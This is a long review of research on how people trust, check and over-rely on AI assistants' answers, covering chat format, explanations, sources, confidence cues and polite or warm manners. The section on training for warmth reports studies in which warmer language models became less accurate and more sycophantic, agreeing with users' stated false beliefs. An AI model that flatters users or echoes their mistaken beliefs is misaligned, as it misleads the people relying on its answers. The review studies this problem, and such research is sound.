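In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to an AI tool's uneven ability. They showed 577 adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for chances to use the tool themselves, earning $0.50 each time it produced the right diagram.

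Average bids were $0.27 after participants saw one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The tool's success rate in the demonstration fell by 44% between the first group and the last (from 90% to 50%), while bids fell by only 22%. This looks like poor resolution, though participants had reason to be cautious about a sample of ten attempts, and success also depended on how well they wrote their own instructions.

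Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complex ones, because they are surprising. But the average bids were $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, not a significant difference. The researchers suggest that people may accept a tool with strange weaknesses if they can learn what those are. Calculators are very unlike people, yet users depend on them because they know what calculators can do. The average bids don't show whether participants had learned the pattern well enough to bid less on the kind of diagram the tool got wrong.

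### When distrust costs more than it saves

People can also trust a system too little. Anthis and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people abandoned simple algorithms after seeing minor mistakes and judged them more harshly than they judged human advisers. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, possibly because they expect it to be flawless, so any error stands out. But Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note that more recent research contradicts the idea that people expect perfection. Overconfidence may also contribute. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed just as well.

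Becoming warier after an error is often reasonable, but giving up the assistant altogether is a much stronger response. If a worker thinks error rates of 1% and 5% are equally likely, finding one error in 20 checks should raise their estimate of the chance of the higher rate to about 70%. Finding no errors in 20 checks would justify an equally large shift toward the lower rate.

Suppose that writing a summary by hand takes 30 minutes, while having the assistant write it and checking the result takes 10. Checks find 80% of errors, repairing one takes 10 minutes, and each missed error adds 480 minutes. If 5% of summaries are wrong, 100 summaries take 1,520 minutes with the assistant: 1,000 for producing and checking them, 40 for repairs and 480 for the one missed error. Writing them by hand takes 3,000 minutes, even if the worker makes no mistakes. Writing by hand would save time only if the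 assistant got more than about 19% of summaries wrong.

When the stakes are higher, writing by hand can take less time overall. If an error that gets through wastes 4,800 minutes, writing by hand becomes faster once the error rate reaches about 2%. A worker who refuses to use the assistant for board papers may therefore be right, but refusing to use it for internal notes would probably waste time.

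Distrust also tends to last, because someone who stops using a system no longer sees how it performs. Lee and See argue that a small initial difference in trust between two people can therefore grow large, as one keeps using the system and trusts it more while the other avoids it and trusts it less. When developers replace an assistant several times a year, a worker may be avoiding the current model because of an older one's mistake.

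### Why a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for behaviour

Asking staff how much they trust the assistant may not reveal either problem. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. On average, the correlation across people was quite low, so those who trust a system more do not necessarily depend on it more. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites evidence that trust may not predict whether people detect a system's failures either.

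Lee and See attribute the gap to workload, time pressure, the effort of using a system and confidence in one's own ability, all of which affect behaviour separately from trust. A worker who rates an assistant as untrustworthy may still paste in its summary because a briefing is due. Similarly, the students in Skitka's flight simulation underestimated the aid's accuracy but followed most of its wrong instructions.

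*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) notes that most earlier studies measured trust with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment, which cannot show how trust changed during it. Even a well-timed questionnaire can be a poor guide to behaviour. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, errors on simple diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI significantly more than errors on complex ones did, yet the two groups' bids did not differ significantly. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

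## How the form of a chat answer affects checking

Most of the automation in the older experiments sounded an alarm, gave a prompt or suggested a rating. A conversational assistant writes a finished answer, usually with reasons and sometimes with links, and lets the user ask more questions. Apart from any effect of a friendly tone, these features can help with some steps of checking and hinder others. For example, a convincing explanation may settle a doubt that would have led the user to check, while a link to the right page makes checking quicker.

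### One finished answer

Someone who looks up a figure with a search engine sees several pages, can tell who published them, and may notice that they disagree. A language model's single answer offers fewer of these cues, as Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. They asked 90 people to choose the better car for a delivery business from each of five pairs, where the better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool built on the language model GPT-3.5 that replied in sentences. For one car in the fifth pair, the tool often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down.

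| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct on the first four pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the fifth pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The tool's replies depended on how users worded their questions, and the 47% is also the share of users who received a correct answer. Of the 51 users, 24 received a correct answer and chose the right car. The other 27 received a wrong answer and chose the wrong car, a miss rate of 100% on this pair. None of them looked up the doubtful measurement again, although it made a large car seem oddly small inside. On average, the tool's users rated its results about as reliable as the other group rated the search engine's.

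In the published version of the study, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately made the tool unable to hold a conversation. Their result therefore applies to ready-made answers, not dialogue. It is also based on only one error, made by an old model that provided no links.

A small study of ChatGPT had a similar result. The Decoder's *Study compares ChatGPT's and Google's search performance and user experience* reports that people who fact-checked a news story with ChatGPT scored 5.83 on average, compared with 8.37 for those who used Google. Being able to ask more questions doesn't guarantee a better result either. Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical study in which members of the public who used a language model identified conditions no better than people who used their usual resources, although the models alone did better.

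### Fluent prose in a chat window

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people. To separate the effect of the chat format from the effect of the words, the experiments presented identical texts in different forms. Participants watched a chatbot type out short general-knowledge texts, heard a voice assistant read them, or saw them as encyclopedia entries. Half the texts contained errors or contradictions. Participants rated each text's credibility but did not talk to the chatbot.

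In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate texts from inaccurate ones when they heard them than when they read them in the encyclopedia. People who read the texts in the typed chat did significantly worse than encyclopedia readers only in the second experiment, so the evidence that typed chat makes this harder is weaker.

Fluent prose can't explain that difference, because the words were identical and people found the two written versions about equally easy to process. But the chat gave them a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being (in the first experiment, 3.72 out of 7, compared with 2.49 for the encyclopedia). Anderl and colleagues suggest that people bring habits from human conversation, in which they expect the other person to try to be truthful. Fluency may still affect credibility, since people who found the texts easier to process also found them more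 credible, but neither experiment compared fluent answers with clumsy ones.

In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) tested 405 people with two true and two false health texts. The table gives average credibility ratings out of 5.

| | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
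| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The chat format made false texts more credible but left the ratings of true ones almost unchanged, so participants became worse at telling the two apart. Forum posts raised the credibility of false texts even more, so the effect isn't specific to AI. However, the forum page included a username that suggested health expertise, and the article had a photograph, so the formats differed in more than how conversational they were. Frequent users of language models were no better at resisting the false texts in the chat format.

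Both studies measured doubt, not verification. A person who finds a false answer fairly credible might still check it before acting on it.

### Explanations

An assistant that reports a 21% fall in complaints will often add an explanation for the fall, which in principle gives the worker something more to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied the effect of explanations on 308 people answering difficult factual questions. Each person saw answers from a fictional assistant, some right and some wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

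Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People were also more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Explanations therefore seem to have made people doubt the answers less, without helping them doubt the wrong ones in particular.

Explanations that contradicted themselves were an exception. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or there was none. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and these had arisen naturally, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. An assistant that contradicts itself less often would give workers fewer of these clues that an answer is wrong.

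*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect when 95 people judged whether tutors had praised students effectively. GPT-4 supplied a verdict, sometimes with written reasoning and sometimes with the relevant words highlighted. When the verdict was wrong, trained tutors followed it 66% of the time if they saw only the verdict and 75% if they also saw the reasoning. Across all participants, reasoning significantly increased this overreliance, while highlighting did not.

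Adding reasoning or highlighting to the verdict did not significantly improve the tutors' overall accuracy, but it increased their time per item from about 6 seconds to more than 10.

### Stated confidence and expressed doubt

An assistant can also colour its figures to show the model's confidence in them. In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured a figure red when the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On a pair of cars chosen to produce an error, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the tool also coloured higher-probability figures green.

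The colours worked by prompting people to ask again. Among people whose first question covered the whole comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw colours asked a useful follow-up question about this pair, compared with 2 of the 19 who didn't see them. But the researchers had given the model correct measurements for everything except the first question about this pair. Red was therefore a more reliable sign of an error than it would be in ordinary use, and asking again was unusually likely to produce the right figure.

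Assistants can also express doubt in words. Spatharioti and colleagues cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance, although the effect depended on the exact wording. But *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models of the time systematically failed to convey their uncertainty, which led people to rely too much on wrong answers.

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and expresses doubt about 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. A worker who checks only the doubtful answers will examine 150 of them and can catch up to 60 errors. The other 40 errors are among the 850 confident answers, an error rate of 4.7%. If the assistant expressed doubt equally often about right and wrong answers, the worker couldn't use its doubts to decide which answers to check.

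### Sources

Links to sources mainly affect verification, by making it faster. In the earlier case, a missed error loses the organisation 480 minutes and a check finds 80% of errors. If a link to the right page cuts a check from 5 minutes to 1, the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile falls from 1.3% to about 0.3%.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Explanations were better than sources at getting people to accept right answers, but worse at keeping them from relying on wrong ones.

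Links to sources do little to help people catch an assistant's errors if people don't open them. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on an assistant's links. They also cite one which found that search tools built on language models often gave inaccurate sources or made statements their sources did not support. Links can also reassure people who don't read them. Kim and colleagues' participants were more confident when they saw sources, and less likely to ask follow-up questions.

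### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant could instead find the relevant passages and leave the conclusion to the user. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Raters recruited online, who could search the web, judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and based its confidence on how often the runs agreed.

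The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while individual raters were right about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Using the majority vote on these sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then compared ten groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table compares the main results for the 280 sentences with those of the group that had no help.

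| What raters saw | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better (79.3%, up from 71.3%) | No significant change (64.0%, compared with 61.5%) |
| Overall verdict | Better | No significant change |
| Overall verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | Better (86%) | Worse |
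| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Reasoning combined with verdicts helped more when the fact-checker was right, but it also led raters to repeat the fact-checker's errors. The overall verdict alone slightly lowered accuracy when it was wrong, but the drop was not significant.

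Raters can simply adopt a verdict if they see one, but with only quotations they have to decide what the evidence implies. The quotations may also have been sound in many cases where the verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they classified the help as right or wrong by the final verdict, not by the quality of the evidence.

In another round, 264 people worked with quoted evidence. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 difficult sentences, which raised the accuracy of the combined system to 91.3%.

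In a later round, quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences. Raters from the same pool had more practice by then, and individuals without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. Showing the fact-checker's full output, including verdicts and confidence, made raters significantly less accurate. Better raters probably had less to learn from the fact-checker but could still be misled by it.

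These results come from the sentences the fact-checker was least certain about. A worker using an assistant on routine questions would see far more correct verdicts, so the balance of benefit and harm could differ. The results also don't support permanently using one form of help, because its value changed as people improved.

### More detail, more acceptance

Designers might show users more of how an AI reached its advice to help them check it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the final advice. Others also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the technical details, written explanations, or both. The table compares the simplest display with the fullest one.

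| | Final advice only | With assessments and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| d′ | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| c | 0.31 | 0.56 |

The values of d′ and c follow from the first two rows. People who saw the fuller display were almost as poor at telling right advice from wrong, but they were more reluctant to reject advice. Their accuracy was higher because the advice was usually right. Accepting all of it would have given them 75% accuracy, more than either group achieved.

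The four groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree in how often they rejected wrong advice. But when Mishra and colleagues pooled the groups with and without separate assessments, they found a significant fall in the rejection rate, from 41.9% to 35.8%.

When the two assessments agreed, showing them lowered the rate at which participants rejected wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%, but it made almost no difference when they disagreed. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

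### Asking the assistant to check itself

A worker who doubts the 21% figure may ask the assistant whether it is sure. This isn't verification in the sense used here, because the second answer comes from the same system. Suppose 90% of an assistant's answers are right and that, when asked again, it repeats 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A repeated answer then has a 91.4% chance of being right, only slightly higher than the 90% before the worker asked.

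An independent source is more useful. If it confirms 95% of the assistant's right answers but shares only 5% of its errors, its agreement raises the chance that an answer is right from 90% to 99.4%. If the assistant changes its answer, the chance that the first one was wrong rises from 10% to about 31% in this example, but the change doesn't show which answer is correct. Kim and colleagues note that language models often change their answers when users challenge them.

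*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when users discussed doubtful answers with an assistant. The researchers recruited 77 people from two universities for three tasks: ranking items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. They planted plausible errors, such as false admission prices, in the answers of the assistant, which was built on GPT-4.

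In the ranking task, the researchers found a group of nine heavily reliant users who paused before writing to the assistant. Some questioned its answers, for example by objecting that there is no air on the moon, but eventually accepted them. One participant reported that the assistant "convinced me". The researchers had instructed it to justify its errors, so a real assistant might have admitted some of them. Even so, users who check their doubts only with the assistant have no independent evidence to weigh against a persuasive reply.

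Records of clicks, scrolling and copying revealed other differences between people who kept many of the planted errors and those who kept few.

| Task | Users who relied heavily on the assistant | More careful users |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Article summary | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks | Read the task first and edited specific words |
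| Survival ranking | Returned to the assistant for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items themselves |

Several careful users also said they had formed their own idea of the answer or trip before using the assistant, so they could compare its version with their own. Experiments in clinical decision support have tested whether it helps to require people to make their own judgment before seeing the system's advice.

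The patterns do not show that any of these habits prevented errors, because more motivated or knowledgeable people may both read the task carefully and notice more mistakes. Participants also had only 15 minutes for each task, which may have encouraged copying. Some of the patterns came from small groups.

### General and targeted warnings

The easiest way to encourage checking is a standing notice that the assistant can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that such warnings have weak and mixed effects. In one study, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used diagnostic advice. In another, measures that included a general disclaimer made people more sceptical of AI overall but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements.

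At best, such a notice makes the worker more willing to challenge any answer. The raters in Jain and colleagues' study saw several warnings that the fact-checker could mislead them and still followed its wrong verdicts.

A targeted warning describes a specific way a system tends to fail, such as misreading tables in scanned reports. Blanchard and colleagues found this approach more promising, though they had little evidence. In a study covering three kinds of task, descriptions of a system's typical failures helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately. Such a description could become misleading if a developer replaces the model and the new one fails in different ways.

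A warning also does not necessarily free an organisation from responsibility. Blanchard and colleagues cite a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on the airline's website.

The review also shows how little researchers know about what happens before people accept an answer. All 18 studies in its main table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. When people rely on an answer less, researchers usually infer that they doubted or checked it. If sources reduce overreliance, for example, people may have read the linked pages or merely become more suspicious of the answer.

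None of the reviewed studies compared different kinds of content within the same experiment, so they can't show whether people are more likely to check a figure or a medical claim than an ordinary statement. This matters for targeted warnings, which depend on people treating some kinds of answer more carefully than others.

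## How a friendly or polite manner affects checking

An assistant can give the same wrong figure plainly ("Complaints fell by 21%") or in a friendly tone ("Great question! You'll be pleased to hear that complaints fell by 21%", followed by a smiling emoji). Some experiments support the idea that friendliness makes people less alert, but in others people performed better with a polite system or caught more of its errors.

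Researchers disagree partly because they varied different things. Some studied warmth, meaning friendly wording, praise and emojis that lead users to infer good intentions. Others studied etiquette, meaning how closely a system's messages follow the conventions of polite communication at work. A system can have either without the other. For example, a terse alarm that waits until the pilot has finished a radio call has good etiquette but no warmth, while a chatbot that interrupts someone's work to compliment them is warm but has poor etiquette.

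### Etiquette in the cockpit

The best-known experiment on etiquette is in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* (Parasuraman and Miller, 2004), which concerns complex machines that make little attempt to seem like people. Participants diagnosed engine faults in a simulated aircraft with advice from an automated system. The system was right either 60% or 80% of the time, and its etiquette was either good or poor.

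Good etiquette largely made up for low reliability. People using a system with good etiquette that was right 60% of the time performed nearly as well as people using a system with poor etiquette that was right 80% of the time.

*Could you be a little nicer?*, a follow-up study with friendly and rude voices, describes the poor etiquette in this experiment as repeated interruptions. An interruption takes attention away from the diagnosis even when it is worded courteously, so the experiment is better evidence for letting people finish what they are doing than for friendly language. Later papers often describe it as a comparison of polite and rude automation, which suggests a difference in tone.

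Miller defines etiquette as the roles and acceptable behaviour of everyone in a shared social setting, and treats politeness as only one type of it. He took up the subject because many "intelligent" interfaces behaved like small children, interrupting people to show off what they could do. Pilots found early versions of one helicopter assistant much too eager to help. Its designers noticed that human crews spent nearly a third of their time discussing their plans, so they let the assistant state its intentions and take instructions. Performance seems to have improved, and pilots' acceptance of the system improved more.

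Good timing can also have drawbacks. Dorneich and colleagues (2012) tested an assistant that followed social conventions about when to interrupt, and found that people were less aware of their secondary tasks.

Parasuraman and Miller's result is also limited evidence about missed errors. They had only sixteen participants, some of them pilots, and they compared overall performance, which can improve even when the miss rate rises.

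### Rude feedback and greater reliance

In *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance*, Guyton, Pak and Rovira (2023) found the reverse for automation that recommends decisions. Bad etiquette made people rely on the automation more, which improved their performance when the automation was at its most capable. Bad etiquette also increased their workload and lowered their self-confidence.

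Guyton (2021), in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. The analysis covered 204 students. Some played a taxi dispatcher who had ten seconds to match the closest taxi and customer on a map, and others played a battlefield commander with an equivalent task. An automated assistant either listed the possible pairs in random order or ranked them from best to worst. Its calculations were correct 60% of the time in some rounds and 80% in others.

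All students received the same advice, and etiquette differed only in the message that appeared after each attempt. The good-etiquette group received praise for right answers and an apology for wrong ones. The bad-etiquette group received a bare "correct answer" or a rebuke such as "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare".

With ranked advice, students who received the rebukes chose correctly 73.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for students who were treated politely. Etiquette made no difference in the battlefield task. The reported tests seem to be based on counting each student's rounds as if they came from different people, which makes a small difference between groups look more certain than it is.

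Guyton and colleagues suggest that rude feedback lowers people's confidence, so they rely more on the automation. If so, the gain in performance comes with more commission errors. Someone who always took the top-ranked pair would have been right about 80% of the time in the better rounds but would have missed every error. The published abstract reports that bad etiquette can increase automation bias but doesn't give a miss rate.

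### A polite chatbot that gave false answers

Pak and colleagues wanted to know whether the same would happen with a chatbot. They expected that neutral wording, which makes no effort to spare the user's feelings, would affect people as rudeness does and lead them to accept more false answers.

In the study, 196 students took a quiz of 30 hard multiple-choice questions. Seventy-six students had no help, 68 had a neutral chatbot and 52 had a polite one. Both chatbots were simulated and typed out prepared answers word by word. Nine of the 30 answers, chosen at random for each student, were false, and each false answer matched one of the options. After every question, students learned whether they had chosen correctly.

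Pak and colleagues report that the polite group was modestly better at telling true answers from false ones and more inclined to call an answer wrong, which they code as a more "conservative" response bias.

The paper gives "false alarms", which are misses in the terms used here, as 0.25 for the neutral group and 0.20 for the polite group. These figures must be shares of all 30 questions. If they were shares of the false answers alone, students with the polite chatbot would have accepted 62% of its 21 true answers and rejected 80% of its nine false ones. They could then have scored at most 67% on the quiz, but they scored 69%. The table gives the figures as shares of the true and false answers, with d′ and c calculated from the results.

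| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted | 91% | 89% |
| False answers accepted (miss rate) | 83% | 67% |
| d′ | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| c | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Quiz score | 68% | 69% |

On these figures, students accepted about 7.5 of the nine false answers from the neutral chatbot and six from the polite one. This is a larger benefit than the paper's sensitivity measure suggests, which rose only from 0.79 to 0.80. Those printed values match the formula's results for the unconverted shares. With the converted rates, the same measure rises from about 0.64 to 0.73. All these recalculated values are approximate because they are based on rounded group averages.

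The students missed 83% of the errors, but they had little reason to reject an answer they couldn't disprove. The chatbot was right 70% of the time, while the unaided group scored 39%, so a student who wanted a good score and had no other source would often do best to follow the chatbot. The quiz therefore tested whether students doubted an answer and recognised it as false, but hardly tested verification.

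### Whether the odd wording explains the result

Pak and colleagues made the polite answers by asking a chatbot to add two politeness markers to each neutral answer, and the results could be strange. In the printed example, the question is who designed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California. The polite true answer begins "With respect, Julia Morgan", as though the chatbot were contradicting someone. The polite false answer credits an invented architect, Giancarlo Fabbroni, and ends by suggesting that the subject "warrants polite further inquiry".

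That ending could easily make readers doubt the answer, and it appears only in the false version. If other false answers contained similar hints, the hints could explain why students rejected more false answers without rejecting many more true ones. Odd phrasing in every answer would have made students suspicious of the true ones as well. Students with the polite chatbot also found the quiz more mentally demanding (4.71, compared with 3.75), perhaps because they read more carefully or because the text was harder to follow.

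Pak and colleagues print only one set of answers, so the hints in it may be unusual. They suggest that politeness drew people's attention to the answers, but acknowledge that the novelty of a polite chatbot might have drawn it instead. Their original explanation, that neutral wording makes people less sure of themselves, fits the results less well, since the two groups rated their own knowledge about equally (2.65 and 2.73) and didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the chatbot.

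Researchers could test this by asking other people to rate how strange each answer sounds and how much doubt it expresses, then repeating the quiz with polite answers that read naturally. If the benefit disappeared, the original wording probably caused it.

### Warm answers when people can search the web

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested a chatbot that was friendly in a more familiar way, and let people check its answers. They gave 199 people recruited online six multiple-choice questions each, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 displayed an answer to each question. Three of the six answers were common mistakes that also appear in search results.

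Half the study design compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one. The warm chatbot rewrote the neutral chatbot's answers, so the facts stayed the same. Every warm answer began "Amazing question!", contained emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could question the chatbot, press a button to search the web, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

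When the chatbots were wrong, people agreed with the warm one more often than with the neutral one. The odds of agreeing were about twice as high (coefficient 0.72, p = .030). Someone with a 35% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 53% chance of accepting it from the warm one. The estimate is imprecise, because its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 3.9 for the odds ratio.

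Warmth increased agreement with right answers by almost as much (a coefficient of 0.66, p = .057). Only the effect on wrong answers was statistically significant, but the two estimates are too close to show that warmth affects agreement with right and wrong answers differently. They suggest a change in response bias, in which people became less likely to reject any answer from the warm chatbot but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

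Yazan and colleagues may have found no detectable effect on accuracy because half the answers were right, so extra agreement helped on some questions and hurt on others. People who rejected a wrong answer could also still choose incorrectly, because two other wrong options remained.

The chatbot's warmth did not detectably change whether people verified answers. Verification seemed to be mostly a personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult outside sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. If warmth matters, it seems to matter after the search, when someone has to choose between a friendly answer and a website that contradicts it.

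Opening more websites didn't predict higher accuracy, probably because the researchers had chosen questions where websites mislead people. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they may have differed in other ways.

Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of them disliked it. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong despite being so cheerful, while another said its enthusiasm was part of why they trusted it. Workers may therefore be unable to say reliably whether a chatbot's tone affects them.

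### Warmth when no answer is correct

The same researchers found no sign that warmth makes an assistant more persuasive (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026, *Personalized to Persuade*). They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a city that planned to build a flood barrier. In the scenario, experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts, and then decided again.

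The assistant was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis. It also either explained its arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, or gave them without tailoring. All four versions made the same arguments.

The neutral, untailored assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, and tailoring alone had almost the same effect. The assistant that was both warm and tailored was about as persuasive as the neutral one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or that emojis made the assistant seem less competent. The warm and tailored answers also differed from the neutral ones in length and readability. After adjustment for these differences, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer statistically significant.

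Decisions changed much more than confidence did. In every group, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. The researchers detected no effect of warmth on these reversals, although a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

The scenario had no right answer, so the experiment can't show how often people miss an assistant's errors. It measured how readily people defer to an assistant that disagrees with experts. Someone who changes their mind after hearing good arguments has not necessarily made a mistake.

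### How training for warmth affects accuracy

The experiments so far changed the assistant's manner but not its accuracy. In practice, making an assistant friendlier may also make it wrong more often. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama.

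The researchers took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then trained each model further on the rewritten conversations and compared it with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, whose error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. On average, error rates rose by 7.43 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms. The rise was largest on the medical questions, at 8.6 points.

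Ibrahim and colleagues also tested sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's opinion even when it is false. They added a mistaken belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both the warm models and the originals made more errors when users did this, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher. The gap was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. Even without a false belief, expressions of sadness widened the gap from 7.43 to 11.9 points.

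Further training can damage a model whatever its purpose, so as a control the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a "cold" style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of the conditions tested. Further training alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the warm models' decline, though the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

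The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who relied on these tests could therefore miss the problem. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only to 6.99 points.

Employers seldom retrain a model, but they can often add standing instructions about its tone. Ibrahim and colleagues tested such instructions on three models and found a similar but weaker and less consistent loss of accuracy. The largest losses, of up to 14 points, came when users stated a false belief.

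Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the trade-off between warmth and correctness from people, who often soften the truth or avoid contradicting each other to preserve a relationship. People who rate answers during training may also reward warmth over correctness. Neither cause would make the trade-off inevitable. A developer could train a model on examples of friendly disagreement, although the study didn't test whether that works.

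The exact figures may not apply to current assistants or to office work. The five models date from 2024, and large developers use more elaborate training methods. The questions tested general and medical knowledge, whereas an office worker often asks for a summary of a document. But the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that OpenAI withdrew a change to ChatGPT's personality because of concerns about sycophancy.

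### Combining the two effects

A friendly manner can affect the number of uncaught errors in two ways, by changing how often the assistant is wrong and by changing how often the worker notices:

uncaught errors = answers × error rate × miss rate

The table applies this formula to 1,000 answers. All the numbers are invented to show how the effects combine.

| | Error rate | Miss rate | Uncaught errors |
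|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | 8% | 50% | 40 |
| Warmth only makes the worker less critical | 8% | 60% | 48 |
| Warmth only makes the assistant less accurate | 12% | 50% | 60 |
| Warmth does both | 12% | 60% | 72 |

The error rate rises by half and the miss rate by a fifth, so the number of uncaught errors rises by 80% (1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8). An experiment that used the same answers in both tones would find only the increase in the miss rate, from 40 to 48.

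A warm manner could also make the worker more critical, as the polite wording seemed to do in the quiz. If the miss rate fell from 50% to 40% while the error rate rose to 12%, the worker would still miss 48 errors. The miss rate would have to fall to 33% for the worker to miss no more errors than before.

The calculation applies the same miss rate to the additional errors as to the others, but errors caused by sycophancy are probably harder to catch. Suppose the worker writes, "Complaints fell by about a fifth, didn't they?" and the assistant wrongly agrees. The worker already believed the false figure, so they have less reason to doubt it. If the worker missed 60% of the 80 ordinary errors but 90% of the 40 additional ones, 84 errors would get through instead of 72.

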